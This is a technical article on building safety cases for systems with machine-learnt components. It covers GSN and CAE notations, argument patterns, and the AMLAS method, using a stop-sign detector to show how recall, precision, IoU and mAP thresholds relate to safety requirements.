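# From argument patterns to evidence in machine-learning safety cases

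## Safety cases, argument patterns and machine-learnt components

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Safety cases have a long history in nuclear power, rail, aviation and defence, and regulators in some industries require one before a system may operate. Developers now also write them for systems with machine-learnt components, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules written by a programmer. The software that detects pedestrians or road signs in a car's camera images is a common example.

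The word "acceptably" implies that some risk remains, and the author has to argue that it is low enough. The use and the environment also matter, since a machine that is safe behind a fence with trained staff may be dangerous in a school workshop. Engineers also use the broader term "assurance case", which covers arguments of the same form about security and other properties.

The organisation that develops or owns the system normally writes the case. Many of its readers, including independent assessors, certification authorities and regulators, can refuse to accept it. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), developers use the case to show that they considered the risks in design and testing, regulators check it before approval, and auditors use it to hold the owner to account from one version to the next. Car makers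 will soon have to work this way under international rules. On 24 June 2026 a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems, which rests on a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) received the draft regulation on 28 July, and six months must pass before it legally counts as adopted.

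### Two notations for the argument

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, which makes a missing step easier to see than in prose. *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (Odu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is the most widely adopted notation. GSN originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, and its definition is maintained by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a body of practitioners registered in England. It has six core elements.

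| Element | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The press is acceptably safe to operate in this plant |
| Strategy | How the goals below bear on the goal above | Address every identified operating hazard |
| Solution | A reference to a piece of evidence | The inspection report |
| Context | Information that fixes the scope or the terms | The press design; the plant |
| Assumption | A statement that the author leaves without support | The engineers have identified all credible hazards |
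| Justification | A reason for choosing a claim or a strategy | A recognised standard permits this approach |

The press is a fictional factory machine that SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) uses to teach the notation. (The example has no assumption or justification, so the last two rows adapt other examples from the standard.) The top goal is that the press is acceptably safe to operate in one named plant. One strategy supports this goal by addressing each operating hazard in turn, which produces a second level of goals. One of these is that the engineers have sufficiently mitigated the danger of an operator's hands getting trapped in the drive machinery. Two claims at a third level support that goal: a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts, and the press halts safely if someone tampers with the cage. The claim about the cage is supported by a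 further claim that the design provides adequate protection, which rests on an inspection report. The claim about tampering has only a note beneath it that more explanation is required.

Such a diagram has two kinds of link. A "supported by" link runs from a claim down to the claims or evidence beneath it, and an "in context of" link attaches context, assumptions and justifications at the side. Loops are not allowed, so no claim can end up supporting itself. Context and assumptions apply to the element they are attached to and everything below it, but a justification applies only to its own element. Anyone who moves the press to a different plant therefore has to re-examine the whole structure, including the part about the cage.

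An author who draws two goals under a third asserts that the two together suffice for the third. SCSC is explicit that using the notation does not establish the truth of an argument. The press example lists three operating hazards, and a reader who can name a fourth has found a gap in the argument.

The other common notation, claims-arguments-evidence (CAE), comes from the safety consultancy Adelard and has fewer parts. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines a claim as a statement that someone can assess as true or false, an argument as a description of the approach to supporting it, and evidence as a reference to a document such as a hardware reliability report. Writers may leave out the argument where the step is obvious to the intended readers. The press example translates easily into CAE. Its goals become claims, the hazard-by-hazard strategy becomes an argument, the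 inspection report is evidence, and the information about the plant goes into the text of the top claim. In CAE, "argument" means a single step of reasoning, while in ordinary use, and in the definition of a safety case, it means the whole chain.

### Patterns and their blanks

An argument pattern is a reusable safety argument with blanks for the facts of a particular system, so engineers can adapt the argument for one factory's press to a similar press in another factory. The safety researcher Tim Kelly introduced the idea, drawing on design patterns from software engineering. Odu and colleagues found 92 studies on argument patterns from two decades, and observed new patterns emerging for systems that use machine learning.

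Reusing an argument pattern saves effort. It also spreads good practice from people who have built a convincing case to people who have not, according to *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the York method AMLAS. Paterson and colleagues also warn that a borrowed argument can be dangerous in a setting it does not fit. Engineers have always copied from old safety cases, and a written pattern at least makes the copying visible. For this reason SCSC wants every pattern to include its intent, the circumstances in which it applies, its assumptions and the work that remains after someone has applied it. The notation has extra symbols for the parts that vary, such as a branch that repeats for each hazard or a choice of one line of argument out of three.

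Authors use "template" and "pattern" in different ways. For SCSC, a "template" is a pattern that needs only data to complete it. Lee and colleagues use "template" for the blueprint of a whole safety case and "pattern" for a smaller fragment of reasoning. Other authors treat the two words as synonyms.

GSN has separate marks for two ways a pattern can be incomplete. A small triangle under an element means that the author must still instantiate it by filling in a blank with the facts or documents of one system. A hollow diamond means that the claim is undeveloped, with no support beneath it yet. An element can carry both marks.

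An aviation example in the GSN standard shows the gap between filling in an argument pattern and producing evidence for its claims. The pattern begins with the claim that "software Y" is acceptably safe to operate within "system Z". A table specifies that Y is the fuel control software, Z is the engine system, and the hazards are fuel starvation and fuel exhaustion. The software can contribute to starvation through its management of fuel distribution, the fuel pump or the cut-off valve. With these entries filled in, one of the lowest-level claims is, in effect, that the pump-management contribution to fuel starvation is acceptably managed. This claim is specific but still unsupported, since an author could fill in the entire table without running a single test. To develop it, somebody has to find out how the pump software can fail, decide what evidence would show that the failures are under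 control, and produce that evidence.

### What a model learns, and how testers count its errors

A trained model is harder to inspect than a physical safety cage. Most of what a developer can say about the model comes from its training data and its behaviour in tests. AMLAS deals mainly with supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples labelled with the right answers.

Paterson and colleagues write the training data as n pairs, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an input, such as a camera image, and each y is its label, such as "stop sign". The pairs reflect an unknown function f that gives the right label for any image. Nobody can write f down as a rule that turns the roughly 6.2 million numbers in a single high-definition video frame into "stop sign". The aim is to learn a function h, the model, that approximates f. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce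 the loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. People usually label the data by hand, so the labels contain mistakes.

Developers need to measure how well a model generalises, meaning how well it performs on inputs it has not seen before, because it could give good answers on the training data by memorising them. To do this, they divide their data into three sets. They build the model with the development data, which includes the training examples and usually a portion for tuning. They compare finished candidates on the internal test data. They test a model on the verification data only once they consider it fit for release, and people independent of the development team should collect and manage this data.

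A second test set is needed because choosing a model by its score on the first biases that score. A team that trains fifty candidates and keeps the best scorer has partly selected for luck, so the winner's score on the internal test data will tend to overstate its performance. If the developers can also see the verification data, the verification score becomes biased in the same way, and no independent check remains.

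An object detector draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each object in an image and classifies the object. It can miss an object (a false negative) or report one that is not there (a false positive). Both errors can be dangerous, since a car may enter a junction at speed if it misses a stop sign, or be hit from behind if it brakes for a phantom one. In their worked example, Paterson and colleagues require the detector to find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres on the planned path, and to report a phantom sign in less than 1% of frames. Because the camera captures each sign in many successive frames, the detector can miss a sign in one frame and still find it in another.

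Testers also use two general measures. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct:

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

Suppose a test has 200 frames with a stop sign and 6,000 without. The detector finds the sign in 190 of the 200 and reports a phantom in 50 of the 6,000. Recall is 95% and the phantom rate is 0.8% per frame, so the detector meets both requirements. But precision is 190 out of 240, or 79%, so about one report in five is false. Adding more frames without a sign would lower precision further, even if the detector stayed the same. Readers of a safety case therefore need to know the numerator and denominator of each percentage to interpret it.

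Testers also score whether a predicted box is in the right place. They use intersection over union (IoU), the area the predicted box and the true box share divided by the area they cover together. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not touch score 0. Suppose the true box is 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. They share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. A tester who requires an IoU of at least 0.5 will count this as a correct detection, but one who requires 0.75 will count the same box as two errors, a missed sign and a false detection.

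Detectors also give each box a confidence score, and a stricter cut-off removes phantoms but causes more misses. Average precision summarises this trade-off by averaging precision over the range of recall, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of average precision over the object classes. mAP is a convenient single figure for comparing models, but its drawback for safety is that it combines missed, phantom and misplaced signs, which lead to different accidents.

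### Operating conditions and the limits of a working model

All such figures hold only for the conditions of the test. In automated driving, the conditions in which a system is meant to work are called its operational design domain (ODD). ISO (2022) includes in the ODD place, time and environment, as well as the state of the vehicle, such as its speed and the capability of its sensors. An ODD might be motorways, dry or wet, in daylight, at up to 110 km/h. A GSN diagram gives the operating environment as context near the top, so it limits every claim below. ISO gives the example of a driver who switches on a motorway function in a town, where the car fails to react to a stop sign. Evidence from motorways does not apply there, but the developer must still consider the case because the standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse.

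Suppose a detector misses a stop sign well inside its domain, and the car drives through a junction. Engineers find no malfunction. The hardware is sound, the code matches its specification, and the model computed its output correctly from its parameters.

The older automotive standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed chip or a programming error. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards that remain when there are no such faults. It calls their cause a functional insufficiency, of which there are two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in what the developers asked for. For example, if they never listed an uncommon road sign, the system cannot handle it properly. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the technology can do, such as a sensor's range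 or a model's accuracy. Either kind can have no effect until a particular circumstance on the road, called a triggering condition, exposes it. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the limited accuracy of the system's perception, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle.

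ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be regarded as a kind of systematic fault. It treats them separately because ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that a function is safe when it works as intended, and so provides no measures for cases where it is not. The two can be hard to tell apart in machine learning, which ISO names as an area where functional insufficiencies arise. If a tired labeller marks fifty stop signs as advertising boards, that is an ordinary human mistake, but in the finished model it appears only as somewhat lower accuracy.

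Engineers can often trace a programming error to a line of code, correct it and show that it has gone, but there is no such line to correct when a detector misses 5% of frames. Retraining may fix the misses that the engineers know about and create others elsewhere. The developer therefore has to show how often the model fails, under which conditions, and whether the rest of the vehicle can compensate when it does.

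## What an argument pattern leaves undecided

The fuel-pump claim in the aviation example was specific but unsupported. Argument patterns for machine learning contain many claims like it. For example, the patterns that Paterson and colleagues published with AMLAS include the claim that the data used to develop and verify the model is sufficient. An engineer can replace "the model" with "stop-sign detector, version 3" in a few seconds, but has to settle five matters that the wording leaves open before anyone can support the claim. The first concerns artefacts, which are the documents, data sets, models, logs and results that the work produces. An artefact becomes evidence when an author uses it to support a claim.

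| What the wording leaves open | Possible answers for a stop-sign detector |
|---|---|
| Which artefact supports the claim | A count of images by weather and lighting, or an expert's written review |
| Which activity produces the artefact | Tagging every image with its conditions, or inspecting a random sample |
| Who does the work, and when | The developers during collection, or a separate team before training starts |
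| What threshold counts | One image for each combination of conditions, or a hundred |
| Why meeting the threshold supports the claim | Experiments in which the miss rate in heavy rain stops falling after a hundred images |

Paterson and colleagues settle some of this by supporting the claim about sufficiency with two others: that the requirements on the data are good enough to make a safe model possible, and that the data meet those requirements. They divide the requirements into four types. Relevance is how well the data match the operating environment and the system's sensors. Completeness is how well the data cover the conditions that affect the model. Accuracy concerns errors in collecting, processing and labelling the data, and balance concerns the number of samples in each class. A validation result supports each type, so an author at least knows which documents to produce.

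The argument pattern leaves open how much data is enough. In the stop-sign example, completeness requires images for every viable combination of six features. Rain, fog and the angle of glare have four levels each, while ambient light, obscuration of the sign and damage to it have three, so there are up to 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. One image of each would satisfy the requirement as worded. A more cautious team might want a hundred of each, or 172,800 images of stop signs alone. The developers in the example find too few images with heavy rain and add synthetic ones, but Paterson and colleagues don't say how many would have been enough.

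The balance requirement has an exact threshold, an equal number of samples for each road sign in the UK's Highway Code, but the reason for it is unclear. Training a detector on as many deer warnings as stop signs does not obviously make it less likely to miss a stop sign, and a developer worried about missed stop signs may well want more stop-sign samples. Paterson and colleagues themselves list the safety justification for such data properties as an open question.

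"Sufficient" also means different things for different data sets. The claim covers the development, internal test and verification data together. Yet Paterson and colleagues want the verification data to over-represent difficult but realistic cases, and do not require it to be balanced or complete. A development set built that way would probably fail the balance requirement, while a perfectly balanced verification set might contain hardly any difficult cases, such as half-hidden signs in fog. Whoever writes a safety case therefore has to answer the five questions more than once.

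### Why the gap is wider for learnt components

Conventional software has the same gap in principle, but its engineers fill it with established standards that grade software by how critical it is and demand more rigorous development and assurance at each higher level. McCloskey, Allsopp and Carter (2019), in *Towards a Safety Argument for Autonomous Systems that Use Machine Learning*, pointed out that machine learning had no such levels yet. They concluded that, until the field agreed on good practice, each developer would need its own argument for why its evidence deserved confidence.

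In an ordinary project, a reviewer can read a detailed specification and object to it. In machine learning, the training data take the place of that specification. If the data include no snow-covered signs, the specification is incomplete, but it contains no incorrect statement for a reviewer to object to. A reviewer who looks through a few thousand pictures may not notice that such signs are missing.

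Tracing a requirement to the part that fulfils it is also much harder with machine learning. In slides for a 2019 defence conference in Stockholm, McCloskey and colleagues write that every line of code in conventional safety work traces back to a high-level requirement, but they doubt that anyone can say what a single parameter does in deep learning. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, add that a requirement may trace only to an entire neural network or a broad set of training data.

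Code review and structural coverage are weaker evidence for a neural network than for ordinary software, because the network's behavior depends largely on numbers learned in training. Structural coverage is the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests have executed. The program that runs a typical neural network consists largely of multiplications and additions in a fixed order, so a single picture of an empty road exercises nearly all of it. Coverage can therefore be close to 100% for a model that has never been given a picture of a stop sign. A code reviewer would read the same program before and after training, since only the numbers it loads have changed. Both kinds of evidence remain useful for the underlying software libraries. Bloomfield and colleagues note that engineers have applied static analysis and formal methods to these libraries. However, a model can still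 be bad when the libraries run it correctly.

McCloskey and colleagues observe that the way models learn can restrict mathematical analysis or rule it out. A safety case then has to rely more on testing. Where only testing is left, they say, even a vast number of test cases cannot prove that the software meets a requirement for every possible input. In an example from their slides, four levers with three positions each have 81 states, which a safety engineer can list and check. Four greyscale pixels have 4.3 billion. For a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, the number of possible inputs has about 1.9 million digits. Most of these images are meaningless noise, so they suggest counting the conditions a system can encounter instead, such as lighting, weather, motion blur and dirt on the sensor. This approach, which produced the 1,728 combinations above, is far more manageable, but someone has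 to choose the conditions and defend the choice.

A developer also cannot simply borrow a threshold from conventional systems. According to the slides, high-integrity safety cases have failure rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per hour, while a good model scores above 95% on a standard test. The slides conclude that a model with 99% accuracy fails at least 1,000 times as often as a typical high-integrity system. That comparison is rough at best, because the model's errors are counted per input and the system's failures per hour. A camera that takes 30 frames a second supplies 108,000 inputs an hour, and many errors on single frames do no harm because the next frame corrects them. To derive a threshold, a developer has to know how the rest of the vehicle uses the model's output.

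### The first patterns, from 2019 to 2021

Some of the people who wrote the early patterns saw this gap clearly. In February 2019, *Towards a Safety Argument for Autonomous Systems that Use Machine Learning* (Allsopp, Smith and colleagues, 2019) presented interim work from a project that the engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash led for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). The project team wanted to determine which types of safety argument are possible for autonomous systems with unpredictable behaviour, and deliberately kept to generic arguments rather than one for a specific system.

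By May they had five principles and nine templates. According to the principles, developers should:

- define safety requirements that address the software's contribution to hazards
- preserve the intent of those requirements in the detailed design
- satisfy the requirements
- identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software
- match the confidence they establish to the software's contribution to risk

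The slides describe the templates as "for producing evidence". The last three are titled "Tests are Sufficient", "Analyses are Sufficient" and "Reviews are Sufficient", so an author again has to work out what "sufficient" means.

A year later, members of the same team turned to the evidence itself, which they called the logical next step. In *Generating the Evidence Necessary to Support Machine Learning Safety Claims*, Allsopp, McCloskey and colleagues (2020) modelled the development of machine-learnt software as a set of artefacts, the information that flows between them and the steps that transform one into another. They used this model to search systematically for places where a hazardous error could enter, and proposed measures to control such errors. For example, when raw images are labelled, a stop sign could be marked as an advertising board. One control is to add a second labeller,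 and the record of disagreements between the two could then serve as evidence. Allsopp and colleagues also discussed whether developers could carry out the proposed measures in practice.

Picardi, Paterson and colleagues at York wrote in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (2020) that argument patterns alone neither detail the artefacts a particular system needs nor guide the activities that generate them. Their own pattern, which grew out of earlier work on diagnosing eye disease, has a short main argument that verification results show the model satisfies its safety requirements in the defined operating context. Anyone using the pattern must add a separate confidence argument for each of six items: the requirements, the operating environment, the model, the development data, the test data and the verification results. Each confidence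 argument lists the properties the item should have, the activities that ensured each property, and the evidence from those activities.

Picardi and colleagues also drew up a process to go with the pattern, which sets out who does the work and when, details that the claim about data left open. They based it on discussions with organisations that develop machine learning for safety-related tasks. The process assigns work to two teams, preferably independent of each other. The development team collects training data, builds the model and logs each change and the reason for it. The assurance team examines that work and collects its own verification data, looking for difficult and rare cases, and withholds this data until the developers have a final model.

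Picardi and colleagues' examples of evidence are less convincing. One requirement is that a diagnostic model should work on scans from UK hospitals. They translate it into a requirement to gather data from all four models of MRI machine in use there, and the evidence is that the training set contains scans from all four. A single scan from a machine would be enough to count it as covered. Another requirement is that the training set must contain "sufficient samples" of pedestrians pushing bicycles, who had caused earlier failures. The evidence is an analysis showing that they are not under-represented. A third requirement does include a number, an accuracy of at least 0.98 when the camera lens has a scratch of up to 1 mm. For evidence, they cite synthetic scratches in the training data and laboratory tests with physically scratched lenses, but they don't report the accuracy that the model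 achieved.

ISO 26262 can serve as a basis for an automotive safety case, but it did not cover machine learning. *A Safety Case Pattern for Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Wozniak, Cârlan and colleagues, later in 2020), from the German research institute fortiss, offered car makers a pattern for arguing that a learnt component correctly implements its safety requirements. The team built the pattern into a wider method for generating automotive safety cases, applied it to a pedestrian-avoidance system and made that safety case available for download. A filled-in example can help a newcomer see which document goes where, but it reflects choices made for one system.

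The report by Bloomfield and colleagues, which Adelard produced for Dstl in February 2021, is much longer, at 135 pages. It has templates for safety requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a sensor that uses machine learning, and changes to the system over time. Much of the text discusses what evidence an author could find for each claim and what might be wrong with it. The team had not yet applied the templates to a specific vehicle, which they named as their next step.

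### Testing the criticism of earlier work

In 2025 Paterson and colleagues reviewed this literature and criticised three earlier proposals: Bloomfield's, a safety argument by Burton and Herd that deals with uncertainty, and *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* by Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021). They said all three gave no guidance on how to link assurance activities and development processes to the argument structures they proposed. Paterson and colleagues were presenting their own method, which supplies such links, so their criticism is worth checking against the three works.

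Bloomfield and colleagues connect evidence to claims in a table that lists types of evidence, each with an example, its role in a safety case and a claim that it might support. In one example, the evidence is that a detector reaches a recall of at least 0.87 and a precision of at least 0.85 on traffic-light images. The matching claim is that the detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them, and a companion claim is that the traffic lights in the data resemble those in the operating environment. They also explain that good results on a general-purpose image collection can show that ready-made software is fast and of good quality, but are unlikely to support a claim about the quality of its predictions in a particular application.

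Another of their examples shows how weak a properly supported claim can be. From 110 disengagements (occasions when a human driver takes over) in 1.4 million miles, they derive the claim that the vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence. Conventional vehicles in the United States average about 2. The high bound seems to come from counting every disengagement as a possible crash, since 110 in 1.4 million miles is already 79 per million. A developer could support this claim with evidence and still be unable to justify putting the car on the road.

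The charge is fairer for the development process. Bloomfield and colleagues support their claim about training with three others: that the developers have defined an adequate process, that competent staff have followed it, and that it has produced the right results. This leaves the developer to decide which process is adequate. They name some things that can go wrong, such as overtraining, and their report pairs possible objections with remedies. For the objection that trials have produced too little data, one remedy is to calculate early on how much data the safety targets require. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't set out a sequence of activities with named outputs.

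Dong and colleagues cover assurance activities better. They link the safety of the whole system to test results for the learnt component, using established methods of hazard analysis and a statistical model of how often a classifier errs in use. Their templates include the claim that the assessors have rigorously carried out each of the model's four main steps. They also tried their methods on underwater and ground vehicles and published the code and data. But the reliability model is designed for classifiers that are already trained. It can assess a classifier without any account of how the developers labelled the images or chose between candidates, so the criticism still applies to that part of the work.

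On the whole, Paterson and colleagues are right that these two works do not take a developer through the making of a model and show where each output belongs in the safety case. But a reader could easily take their one-sentence verdict to mean that the works offer little help with evidence, which would be wrong. The link to activities was also not new in 2025. Allsopp and colleagues had worked on it in 2020, and so had Picardi and colleagues, all five of whom co-wrote the 2025 paper with one other person. The 2020 process lacked a worked-out stage for putting a model into operation. Picardi and colleagues left that stage to future research, and AMLAS later added it.

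### The case for abstract patterns

There are good reasons to keep evidence out of an argument pattern. The requirement to find a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres depends on the car's speed and brakes, the camera's frame rate and the number of detections the decision software needs before it acts. A loaded lorry takes longer to stop, so it must detect the sign from farther away. If the pattern included these figures, it would fit very few vehicles, and an author under pressure might keep the figures for a vehicle they did not fit.

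Bloomfield and colleagues explain the danger by comparing two kinds of template. A template for a will needs only names and details, because a lawyer has already done the thinking. A word-processor template covers the standard parts of a document and leaves the writer to think about the rest. They regard their own templates as scaffolding for an author's understanding, and one of their tests for a good template is whether it guides people without constraining them. Dong and colleagues argue that there should be no fixed, generic way, for now, to derive safety requirements and break them down for learnt components, because the technology is changing too quickly.

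This defence is strong for thresholds and the choice of test conditions but much weaker for activities and roles, so the criticism still holds for those. Keeping verification data away from the developers and logging design decisions are good practice for a hospital scanner as well as for a car. Picardi and colleagues also showed that an author can keep a pattern abstract and still offer practical guidance, by supplying the guidance through a separate process.

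Abstraction does not prevent thoughtless copying either. Instead of copying a number, a careless author can copy a document title, such as "Data requirements justification report, version 1.2", into the right place, and the diagram will look complete. A reader has to open the report to find out whether it contains an argument or only general assurances.

The hardest of the five questions is why a threshold supports a claim, and a method for deriving thresholds would help answer it more than fixed values would. Paterson and colleagues sketch such a method for missed stop signs. They start with how many misses would be acceptable in 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver, and how many stop signs a car passes in that distance. If one miss is acceptable and the car passes 200 signs, it may miss 0.5% of them. The number of frames in which each sign appears then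 helps determine how often the detector may fail on a single frame. They offer no comparable calculation for how many images of stop signs in heavy rain the training data should contain.

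## Linking activities and artefacts to claims

AMLAS ties each claim in its argument patterns to named artefacts, and each artefact to the activity that produces it. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) published the first version as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. It has 17 activities and 34 artefacts, lettered A to HH. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) give the same count in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, a safety case for an emergency-braking system. The 2025 version by Paterson and colleagues has 18 activities and 36 artefacts, lettered A to JJ. Both versions have six stages, shown here with the 2025 letters.

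| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Claims that the outputs support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements (A); descriptions of the environment (B), the system (C) and the component (D) | Safety requirements for the component (E) | None directly; B to E are context for the top claim, that the component satisfies E |
| 2. Requirements | B, C, E | ML safety requirements (H); validation results (J) | H is a valid restatement of E (J) |
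| 3. Data | H | Data requirements (L) and their justification (M); development, internal test and verification data (N, O, P); generation log (Q); validation results (S) | The data requirements are good enough (M); the data meet them (S) |
| 4. Learning | H, N, O | Development log (U); model (V); internal test results (X) | The type of model, its parameters and the process are appropriate (U); the model passes the internal test (X) |
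| 5. Verification | H, P, V | Verification results (Z); verification data justification (AA) | The model meets each requirement in H (Z); the test was independent and its data sufficient (AA) |
| 6. Deployment | B, C, V; platform specification (EE) | Assumptions log (DD); platform validation report (FF); integration test plan (GG) and results (HH) | Differences in the platform do no harm (FF); the integration tests are sufficient (GG) and the component passes them (HH) |

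Every stage also starts with a blank argument pattern and ends with an activity in which the author fills it in. These blank patterns and completed arguments account for 12 of the 36 lettered artefacts. Of the other 24, only ten go into solution slots, which hold evidence in GSN: J, M, S, U, X, Z, AA, FF, GG and HH. Thirteen provide context. The system safety requirements (A) have no slot, and the pattern assumes that the engineers have identified the ones that apply to the component.

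The model and the three data sets are among the thirteen, so a reader who follows the diagram down to its evidence finds documents about the data and the model. Because an author can attach a context element without supporting it, Paterson and colleagues suggest adding confidence arguments, which explain why an artefact deserves trust, for items such as the environment description. They leave these arguments out of the pattern to keep it readable.

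### From a missed sign to a test score

In the scoping stage, safety engineers work out which of the vehicle's safety requirements the component must meet. These requirements don't yet include any machine-learning metric. Hawkins and colleagues want the engineers to take the rest of the system into account. If a map also shows where the stop signs are, the camera may not have to be as reliable. A human supervisor can also help, but may come to trust the machine too readily.

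The stop-sign detector has three requirements. As before, it must detect the sign in 95% of the frames with a sign within 80 metres (SR1) and report phantom signs in less than 1% of frames (SR2). It must also place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position (SR3).

SR1 can be read in two ways. At a steady 50 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in just under six seconds, and a camera taking 30 frames a second captures the sign about 170 times. If the 95% applies to each sign separately, the detector may miss a sign in about nine of those frames, which the decision software can probably tolerate. If it applies to all the test frames pooled, a detector could pass even if it misses one sign in twenty in every frame.

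In the second stage, developers restate these requirements in terms that they can measure on a model. They then validate the result, usually through expert review or by simulating a system that obeys the new requirements. Paterson and colleagues combine SR1, SR2 and SR3 into one performance requirement, MLR1: the mean average precision for stop signs shall be at least 0.90. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, give the formula for average precision:

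AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

Here Rₙ and Pₙ are recall and precision at the n-th confidence cut-off. With only one class of object, mean average precision is the same as AP. Precision cannot exceed 1, so AP cannot exceed the highest recall that the detector reaches. A score of 0.90 therefore guarantees a recall of at least 90% at some cut-off, but not 95%. For example, a detector that finds 90 of 100 signs with no false detections, and misses the other ten at every cut-off, scores exactly 0.90 even though it misses twice as many signs as SR1 allows.

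MLR1 does not guarantee SR2 either. Suppose precision is 100% up to a recall of 90%, but falls to 20% when a more lenient cut-off raises recall to 95%. AP is then 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.91, which satisfies MLR1. In a test with 200 frames that contain a sign and 6,000 that do not, the detector at the lenient cut-off makes 950 reports to find 190 signs, and 760 of them are phantoms. If each phantom falls in a different sign-free frame, 12.7% of those frames contain one.

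The score also pools signs at different distances. Suppose 600 of 1,000 labelled signs are within 40 metres and the other 400 are between 40 and 80 metres away. A detector that finds all the near signs and 300 of the far ones has a recall of 90% overall, but only 75% for the far signs, which the car needs to see early to brake gently. Ceccarelli and Montecchi scored nine detectors on a public driving data set, giving more weight to objects that were close or on a collision course. In several settings, the detectors that led the standard ranking were no longer the best choice. In *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026) similarly criticise average precision for counting all objects within a range while ignoring safety-relevant information such as their type and speed.

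SR3 is in metres, while the score depends on IoU, the overlap between the predicted and true boxes. For a sign 0.75 metres wide, a sideways error of only 25 centimetres reduces IoU to 0.5, so a test that requires an IoU of 0.5 is much stricter than SR3 for sideways errors. The same test can miss large errors in distance. If the software estimates distance from the size of the box, a box around a sign 80 metres away can be 41% too wide and too tall and still have an IoU of 0.5, but the sign would seem to be only 57 metres away. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) notes more generally that overlap measures treat many kinds of error alike, though some are more dangerous than others.

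To justify the threshold, Paterson and colleagues want developers to calculate distances from the development images and show that an IoU that violates the mAP requirement also violates SR3. A safety case has to show the converse, that any box that violates SR3 also has an IoU below the threshold. The check they propose would show that the threshold is not needlessly strict.

The choice of metric also fits poorly with the team's earlier advice. Hawkins and colleagues ask for requirements on the outputs that matter for safety, rather than generic performance measures, and warn against relying on a single measure. AMLAS allows a developer to require a recall of 95% for signs within 80 metres, at the cut-off the car will use, with separate limits for phantoms and position. Validation could also expose the problem if engineers simulated a detector that satisfies MLR1 but misses mostly distant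 signs, and checked whether the car still stops comfortably. Paterson and colleagues list how to define precise metrics as an open question.

A second requirement, MLR2, covers robustness. The detector must maintain the same score across a table of six features:

- rain: none, low, medium or high
- fog: none, low, medium or high
- glare angle: none, 0, 30 or 60 degrees
- ambient light: normal, bright or dark
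- share of the sign that is hidden: none, 10% or 50%
- damage to the sign: none, minor or severe

Domain experts help to set the ranges, and the safety case has to justify the choice of features. Snow and sensor faults are missing, although Hawkins and colleagues include snow in a similar example and count sensor faults as part of robustness.

### Four properties of the data

The third stage turns the requirements on the model into requirements on the data. Its four data properties come from the survey *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019). Two of them, balance and completeness, are easy to confuse. Balance is internal to the data set, such as whether it has as many stop signs as speed-limit signs, while completeness depends on the world outside it, such as whether the data include the combinations of weather and light that a car will meet.

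| Property | Requirement in the stop-sign example | What the developers report |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The images are representative of those from the car's camera and show only signs found on UK roads | They used a different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution. The images come from Germany, so they must remove signs that do not apply in the UK |
| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole stop sign, including any hidden part | They trained the labellers and checked a random sample of boxes |
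| Balance | Each sign in the Highway Code has the same number of samples | They merged the rare wildlife warnings into one class and left out surplus speed-limit signs |
| Completeness | The samples represent each viable combination of the six features | They found too few images with heavy rain and added synthetic ones |

The evidence for relevance is thin. Ashmore and colleagues gave a data set of German road signs as their example of data irrelevant to a system for UK roads. Removing foreign signs solves only part of the problem. Germans drive on the right, so a stop sign in these images usually stands on the opposite side of the road from a British one. A test on British footage would show whether this difference matters.

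A random check of the boxes is reasonable evidence of accuracy, but its value depends on how many boxes the developers checked and how many errors they found, neither of which the example gives. Label quality can greatly affect a model's performance. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal scans in which a model's errors fell by 30% when three specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of a majority vote.

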